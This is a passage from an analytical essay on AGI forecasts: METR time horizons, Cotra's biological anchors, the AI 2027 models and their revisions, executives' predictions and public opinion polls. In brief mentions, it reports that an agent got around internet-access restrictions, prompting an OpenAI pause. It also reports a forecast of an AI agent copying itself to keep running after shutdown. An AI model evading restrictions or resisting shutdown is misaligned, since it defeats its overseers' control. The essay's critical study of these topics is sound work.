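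The tasks also cover only a narrow range of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The recent acceleration may cover an even narrower range. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for training.

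Some AI companies now publish data about their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, agents' estimated success on the company's research tasks changed as follows:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that the 80% horizon is 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give a figure 33 times higher than his OpenAI estimate, and he finds that the gap is widening.

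Much of that gap may come from a difference in whose working time is measured. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths reflect people new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, who know their projects well, adjusting for the same 5- to 18-fold difference would leave a two- to sevenfold gap.

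Whether real-world progress is slow also depends on the required success rate. One can draw a logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, faster than METR's original trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so the curve became flatter. These estimates are rough, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But they suggest that METR's assurance that the 80% horizon keeps pace with the 50% horizon may not hold for real work.

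Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. METR reports a similar failure in its November update, in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful.

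### What a date for AGI would still need

The trend is best suited to forecasting the horizon a year or two ahead on well-specified software tasks. Even that requires guessing whether the rate of growth will last. METR finds that an exponential curve fits the data far better than a straight line, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and no one can tell from the data where such a curve would level off.

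There are arguments for both faster and slower growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent fast growth to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers could raise that share quickly while it was small, but they have less room to raise it as it gets closer to 100%.

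AI that helps to build better AI would instead speed up progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

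Even if the rate were certain, forecasters would still have to decide which horizon counts as AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had proposed a "one-month AGI", which outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month to do a task. They also noted that new employees often become productive after about a month. Neither reason rules out choosing a year instead, which would delay the forecast date by ten months to two years. Kwa and colleagues also mention that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which no exponential trend reaches.

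Sarma and colleagues more modestly suggest that planners who assume AGI is distant should reconsider once AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Planners can use this threshold without agreeing that it marks AGI.

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to relate AI's time horizon on software tasks to a definition of AGI that includes other work. METR's data don't show how the two are related, so forecasting models that use the horizon have to assume a relationship. HLMI also includes physical work, and an AI's success at debugging code is very weak evidence about when a machine will be able to wire a house.

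## Forecasting models and their revisions

Forecasting models combine several trends with an explicit assumption about what AGI requires. The most influential early model based this assumption on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated it in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, rather than HLMI.

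### From the brain to a median near 2050

Cotra began with an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. She then used several "anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine with similar abilities. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so one anchor was the computation a brain does in that time:

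10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave these two anchors weights of only 5% and 10%. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which are based on estimates of how much training current methods would need to produce a neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain.

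The rest of the model works out when a developer could afford that training. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of GDP. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms, the three trends together give

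1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year

or a tenfold increase about every 2.6 years. At that rate, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast only about eight years too early. The model can therefore turn enormous uncertainty about the brain into a range of a few decades. Its median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a later model.

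Errors in the growth rates change the forecast more. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. Replacing Cotra's rate for algorithms with this one, and leaving the other two rates unchanged, gives a total of 2.4 doublings a year. Progress that takes 30 years at Cotra's total rate would then take about 16, which would move a forecast of 2050 to 2036.

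In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest, so her forecast required less capable AI. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice, and some recent progress had surprised her. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how progress surprised her again in 2026, when her time-horizon forecasts soon looked too low.

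Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. It originally forecast AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data on computing power and algorithms, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Can the brain set the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, and that nobody knows which algorithm the first AGI will use. No one would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts just because the brain runs on about that much power. Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, but it treats them as a steady improvement, not as the discovery of a quite different method. Yudkowsky also noted that forecasts of this kind tend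 to put AGI about 30 years away, as hers did.

Holden Karnofsky replied that biological anchors are better for setting limits than for predicting a year. If something like current methods would work at the scale Cotra estimated, a better method can only bring AI sooner, so her estimate is a rough latest date. This answers part of the objection, but a latest date doesn't determine a median, which depends on how likely someone is to find a shortcut. If current methods wouldn't work at any scale, her estimate doesn't provide a latest date either.

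The AI Futures Project defends the approach by citing its record, which it calls "surprisingly good". Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg has given it a 50% chance by 2028. Both dates look more plausible than they once did, but neither has arrived. Hans Moravec, also on the project's list, predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then changed the date to 2040. His 2010 forecast, the only one of these whose date has passed, was wrong.

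### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. This pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, explains that each added detail made the story less likely but gave readers something specific to check.

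In that post, Scott Alexander cites Kokotajlo's earlier record as a reason to take the scenario seriously. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay forecasting the next five years of AI, which Alexander considers largely correct. Two of the errors Alexander lists are events that happened earlier than forecast. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so his praise is not an independent assessment.

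Behind the scenario were two versions of a timelines model, which gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". One version extended METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

d(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds 10d, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

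*A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), by the critic titotal, made this a central objection. The curve's forecast hardly depends on the starting horizon. It reaches a working month in about 24 months from a horizon of one hour, and in only 39 months from a horizon of one second, which is 3,600 times shorter. With ordinary doublings of 4.5 months, starting from one second instead of one hour would add more than four years. The critique also showed that quite different curves fit the few existing data points, and that a graph the group had circulated did not show the curve its model used.

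Lifland accepted some of the errors and corrected them, but the group kept the accelerating curve. It argues, again in the description of the December 2025 model, that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. That may be a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or support 10% over any other figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, not 45.

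### Five years later, mostly because of the model

In December 2025 the project replaced the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the accelerating version of the old one had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
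| A smaller boost to research from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in a company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The second change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the research a company could do, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a one-off doubling of effort speeds up progress only temporarily. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution between the present and full automation, which was a part of the model titotal had criticised.

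Kokotajlo and Lifland write that these modelling changes moved their views more than new evidence about AI did. A reader who saw only the two dates could easily have concluded that progress had slowed sharply.

### Keeping the milestones apart

The project forecasts several events, which news reports often treat as one:

- An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman coder of 2025 was a somewhat stronger version.
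- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of a company's AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland mean this when they give dates for AGI.
- Superintelligence is further above the best experts than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

The table gives the two forecasters' own medians, which include their adjustments to the model's results. The medians come from two AI Futures Project publications, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The April 2026 dates for AGI are approximate because the update gives only a rough shift of about a year and a half earlier.

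| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

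Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after the corrections to the old model and a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. The moves in April 2026 followed longer time horizons than either man had expected and rapid growth in the use of coding agents. Over a longer period, both men's dates have moved much earlier. Lifland's AGI median was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in July 2022, after he and the other participants in Steinhardt's contest had underestimated progress on MATH. Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, though the 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which need not be the same event as AGI.

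In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his 2027 prediction by years, but they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in each of the next four years and the remaining 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031. The two figures differ by four years even though the forecast has not changed.

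Some reports also mixed up the two forecasters. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo alongside a date of about 2034 for superintelligence. That date probably came from the project's website, which at first showed results based on Lifland's inputs. Sözcü's Turkish news story *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports an October 2026 interview in which Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029.

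Much of the difference between the two men's forecasts comes from how long an 80% time horizon they think an automated coder would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put it at one year and Lifland at 125 years. In a reply to a reader, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland calculated that putting his requirement into Kokotajlo's version of the model moved the date from October 2028 to December 2029. A horizon 125 times as long requires about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model they take only 14 months because the doublings get faster, so the curve that titotal criticised also reduces the effect of this disagreement on the forecast date.

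### Forecasting from the coding speed-up

Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so the project looked for another measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at leading AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. If the speed-up is now u and the excess doubles every D months, the time to reach a speed-up of U is

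t = D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Reaching the requirement takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, so the wait is about 21 months from August 2026, until May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it is about 15 months, until November 2027.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
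| Current speed-up | 2 | Judgement, after a METR study (1.04 to 1.2), another researcher's private estimate (1.7 for AI research work generally) and an Anthropic staff survey (4) |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | Anthropic staff surveys, adjusted because one model was ahead of the company's usual trend |
| Doubling time | 5 months | Judgement, giving weight to colleagues who expected slower growth |
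| Speed-up required | 20 | Judgement, lowered from the full model's figure of 32 |

The forecast depends most on the estimate of the current speed-up, which is also the most disputed input. With the survey's speed-up of 4 and a 5-month doubling time, the date is September 2027. With a speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, it is spring 2030. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

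The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff does not affect the estimated doubling time if its degree stays the same from one survey to the next. The arithmetic is right, but the earlier figure, 1.25, was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later figure, 4, was a geometric mean from a different survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from these differences.

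One reader of the August update raised a more basic problem, that speeding up human coders is not the same as replacing them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual pace, the work would go 20 times as fast, but it would never be finished without the people. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If AI remains unable to do a few tasks for a long time, a 20-fold speed-up could arrive years before an automated coder.

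It would also be hard to tell whether an automated coder has arrived. Another reader objected that no company will ever face the choice in the definition, and that companies would go through a long stage in which losing their engineers would hurt but not ruin them. Lifland acknowledged the weakness but said all the alternatives his team had considered seemed worse.

Kokotajlo's forecasts from time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, which encouraged him. However, he chose the inputs for all three, and the revenue method also requires a guess about an AI company's revenue when it reaches that milestone. The project's members acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing them. Lifland did look at the simple model's results before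 choosing his speed-up inputs.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later the project changed its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. From benchmark scores, METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, its part of the acceleration is

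1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This measures the company's overall progress, not its engineers' coding speed. Overall progress speeds up less than coding does, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and the computing power to run them. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's August version of the model, their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027; Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

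| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending AI's recent gains in choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Running the full model and keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

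Most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The last one also relies on a small and unusual part of the model. If fewer than 4% of the simulated futures match what happened, the model probably had an error, and the runs that did match may have reached the right speed for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

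The size of the surprise also depends on METR's central estimate. METR thought the overall acceleration could be as low as 1.3, in which case AI's part would be only about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also cautioned, Infobae reports, that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations.

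In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi wrote that the change was in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. The blogger puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many forecasters were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's workplace data, which fell further behind AI 2027's projections between June and October. METR and Naam could both be right if AI is improving fastest on well-specified work and research still depends on work that is less well specified.

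### Grading the scenario

The project checks AI 2027 against events and expresses the result as a speed. In its April 2026 update it put the pace of reality at about 65% of the scenario's, based on its review of the predictions for 2025. In August it raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches an automated coder around the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later. If reality moves at a fraction v of that pace, the date is

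2025.25 + 1.75 / v

At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used, this gives mid-2027. At 90% it gives March 2027, and at 65% the end of 2027.

The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", did well, and its estimate that Chinese developers would be about six months behind was close to the seven months the project measured. The section on mid-2026 did worse. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which apparently had not happened. American companies were also not yet secure against AI agents, let alone against the criminal groups and insiders that the scenario's OpenBrain could keep out. The project's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI.

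An independent grader might have reached a different percentage. By August the project had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions from the evaluation, so events don't account for all of the rise from 65%. The range of 70% to 90% depends on which measures the project includes and how it combines them. The project also grades some predictions against its own estimates, including how much AI speeds up AI research. In August that measure was far behind the others, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. In November, after METR's report, the project put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. A measure that changes this much in three months is a poor basis for predicting the year an automated coder will arrive.

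### Forecasts that change what they predict

AGI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, may affect what they predict. An early date may attract money and talent, which makes early arrival more likely, but it may also lead governments and companies to slow down. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting models of this kind increasingly shape expectations and investment. They recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test these models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested.

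In the second case, an accurate forecast can become inaccurate because people believe it. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and each 10 percentage points in a published forecast lead to precautions that lower the chance by 4 points. If a forecaster publishes p, the chance becomes

0.6 − 0.4p

Publishing a forecast of 60% reduces the probability to 36%. The only forecast that remains right after publication is about 43%, where the published probability equals the resulting one. A forecaster would have to predict the public's response as well as the technology, and nobody has measured that response.

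The AI Futures Project wants its forecasts to influence policy. Its November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the group has published a plan meant to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted the plan because of a forecast for 2027, the forecast would look wrong even though it had the effect the group wanted. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* that he had read AI 2027, but that doesn't show that it changed any policy.

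Concern about such effects can also make forecasts worse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details might show other developers how to go faster. The redactions leave outside forecasters without the evidence they most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

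### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Since August 2026 the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The project admits that it was unclear about this before then. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays such as regulation, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The medians from before and after August may therefore be estimates of slightly different things. The November forecast similarly assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

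OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced another pause in September, covering training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

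To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a reader needs the chance of a slowdown and its likely effect. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of matching top experts before 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a substantial slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%

A government official planning for 2028 needs the 38%, but the project publishes only the 50%.

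The pauses so far don't obviously violate the condition. METR still found faster progress at Anthropic in October, and a delay of a few weeks hardly changes a forecast for a whole year. But if no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027 and companies have paused several more times, people could argue indefinitely over whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met. To prevent that, the forecasters would have to state now how many months of lost training would count as a "substantial" slowdown.

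## What the public hears, and how anxious it is

People are more likely to read that the head of an AI company expects AGI in two years than to come across a probability distribution over arrival dates, which few ever see. Such forecasts rarely include a method. Some give a deadline, and several of those deadlines have passed.

### What company heads have said

*2025 in AI predictions*, by the blogger jessicata, collected dated forecasts in the speakers' own words and graded those whose dates had passed. The table draws on that list and on two later statements reported by NDTV, an Indian news outlet. Elon Musk runs xAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI.

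| Made in | Who | Forecast | Deadline | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Musk | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Probably missed |
| 2025 | Musk | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | A few weeks left |
| 2025 | Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
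| 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2028 | Open |
| 2025 | Altman | AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| 2025 | Hassabis | AI that can invent major scientific hypotheses | 2030 | Open |
| February 2026 | Altman | Superintelligence within two years | Early 2028 | Open |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | AGI by 2029 or 2030 | 2030 | Open |

jessicata graded Musk's 2024 forecast "mostly false", because uneven abilities make it hard to say whether a system is smarter than a person. In 2025 Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything", a harder target, but he still expected to wait no more than two years. If it hasn't arrived by the end of December, a forecast made "for sure" earns the worst possible Brier score.

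Whether Amodei's forecast about code was right depends on what counts as code. jessicata called it false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count raw lines, since a simple script can produce any number of them. If a team adds 1,000 lines to its product, 600 of them written by AI, and discards another 8,400 AI-written lines, AI wrote 60% of the code the team used but about 96% of all the code. One commenter thought lines were the natural reading, but agreed that Amodei had been talking about jobs and was probably wrong.

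A forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, has done better. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos passed eight hours at a 50% success rate but not at 80%, so he was right if succeeding half the time is enough.

Of the 11 expired forecasts that jessicata graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were wrong. Eight of the nine overestimated AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament, however, underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Both can be true because, as jessicata acknowledges, people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it.

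### Dates that swing with the mood

Industry talk about when AGI would arrive shifted twice within about a year. In late 2025 the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that people in Silicon Valley had long talked of "AGI in 2027", and it expected 2026 to be a year of delays. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but many had done so by the following autumn.

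Part of the apparent movement in AGI forecasts comes from how they are reported. Demis Hassabis's dates have mostly stayed near 2030, but reports of them have ranged from two years away to ten. *AI in 2026* (Das, Shinde and Aryan, 2026) said he thought AGI could be at least a decade away, but the statement it cited gave a range of five to ten years. In 2025 he also said three to five years, for an AI that could come up with something like relativity from what Einstein knew. In April 2026 Tom's Guide reported that he thought AGI could arrive by 2028, and in May he said 2029 or 2030.

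Altman's two statements are harder to reconcile. He first put AGI before January 2029, then put superintelligence, normally a harder target, before early 2028. NDTV presented the later statement as a forecast of AGI.

Some forecasts concern what companies will claim. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as "No". The journalist Kevin Roose predicted in 2025 that at least one company would make the claim, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's president came close to making it in September 2026, when he said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Because Roose's forecast is about a claim, it may come true regardless of what the systems can do.

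### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Heads of AI companies see results before the public does, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4. They also profit when investors expect a great deal from AI. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's collection of news reports, cites The Verge's report that Anthropic planned to go public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Investors buying at that price would be paying largely for what the company might do later.

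If inside knowledge were a large advantage, company heads should do best on short-range forecasts about their own products. Amodei made such a forecast about code and was probably wrong, while Schrittwieser was right on a lenient reading. Two cases are too few to show whether inside knowledge helps much.

Commercial interest doesn't explain every early date. Kokotajlo wants the industry to pause, and his dates are about as early as the company heads'. As a former OpenAI employee he isn't fully independent of them, but he has no obvious reason to advertise their products. Company heads may also be sincere, and running an AI company may attract people who expect AGI soon, as AGI research does.

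I would therefore treat a company head's predicted date as weak evidence, and give more weight to statements about work already under way than to statements about AGI.

### "AGI 2027."

One widely read forecast of 2026 came from Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, an investor who has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) discloses that he invests in AI companies. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists nine forecasts for the next twelve months. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and the other eight describe events, such as a cyberattack that steals a leading model.

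The State of AI Report (2026) states, in a page on its accuracy, that every prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline. "AGI 2027" does not meet these rules, because it has a deadline but no definition or threshold.

The report deserves credit for publicly grading its own predictions. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, which gives a score of 45% with half credit for partial hits. The score for all 69 graded predictions since 2018 is 57%, and 48% of them were full hits.

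Some of the grades are generous. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best system's accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. The model counted as a hit scored 89.5% against the best system's 90.9% and had about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both conditions. Changing this grade to a miss would lower the share of full hits only from 48% to 46%. The report finds that its misses are mostly about timing, and its examples, such as a company spending over $1 billion to train one model, are events that had not happened by the predicted dates.

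In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis whose title asks whether the prediction can be graded, Lee (2026) points out that the failed prediction about shopping by AI agents was useful. The report had counted the prediction as correct only if a major retailer made over 5% of its online sales this way, so the failure showed that such shopping existed but was still small. Lee argues that unless "AGI 2027" is defined, we will learn nothing from whether people call it right or wrong.

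Lee also offers two defences of the line. It may be more a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and leaving out a definition could be more honest because the choice of definition largely decides the answer. I don't find the second defence convincing, because a forecaster who is unsure which definition to use can give a date for each of several, as some already do for separate milestones.

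### How two words grew

The Hong Kong financial site etnet soon retold the forecast in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* (In 2027 AI will change from a human tool into an entity that makes its own decisions). According to the article, the report predicts very confidently that AGI exceeding broad human intelligence will arrive in 2027, which makes this the last year before AGI.

etnet supplied a definition that the original lacks, and a degree of certainty that two words can hardly express. It treated another of the nine forecasts in the same way. The report had predicted that an AI agent would copy itself and keep running after its original was shut down. In etnet's version this became an escaped AI that pulling the plug can't kill. The State of AI Report invites readers to vote on its predictions and to check them a year later, but etnet's readers learned that they must rethink how humanity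 will survive.

This shows how a forecast can become more definite as it spreads. Whether it made etnet's readers more anxious is unknown, because no one surveyed them before and after.

### How worried people are

Far more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited.

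How worried people are depends heavily on the event they fear and the question they are asked. The extinction figures below come secondhand from Longterm Wiki, which reports polls by YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities.

| Subject | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Pew, August 2024 | Extremely or very concerned about AI causing job loss | 56% |
| Jobs | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | 71% |
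| Extinction | YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity | 43% |
| Extinction | YouGov, June 2025 | Very concerned | 16% |
| Extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

The Pew jobs survey had 5,410 respondents and the Reuters/Ipsos poll had 4,446. Several times as many people worry strongly about jobs as about extinction, though the answer scales differ. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction.

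None of these questions isolates the fear of losing control of AI. Someone who fears that AI will end humanity may be thinking of a system that escapes its makers' control or of a person who uses one to build a weapon. Loss of control could also do serious harm without killing everyone, and a question about extinction misses people who fear only that lesser harm.

The polls also don't measure anxiety in the clinical sense. A standard screening questionnaire, the GAD-7, measures how often a person has had symptoms such as uncontrollable worry in the past two weeks. Someone can tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI and jobs, then not think about it again for a month. The polls show that concern is common, but they are not evidence that forecasts are making people ill.

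AI experts worry less than the public. When Pew put the jobs question to about 1,000 of them, only 25% were extremely or very concerned. Eileen Yam of Pew discussed this gap in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin and noted that much of the debate about AI takes place among insiders and policymakers.

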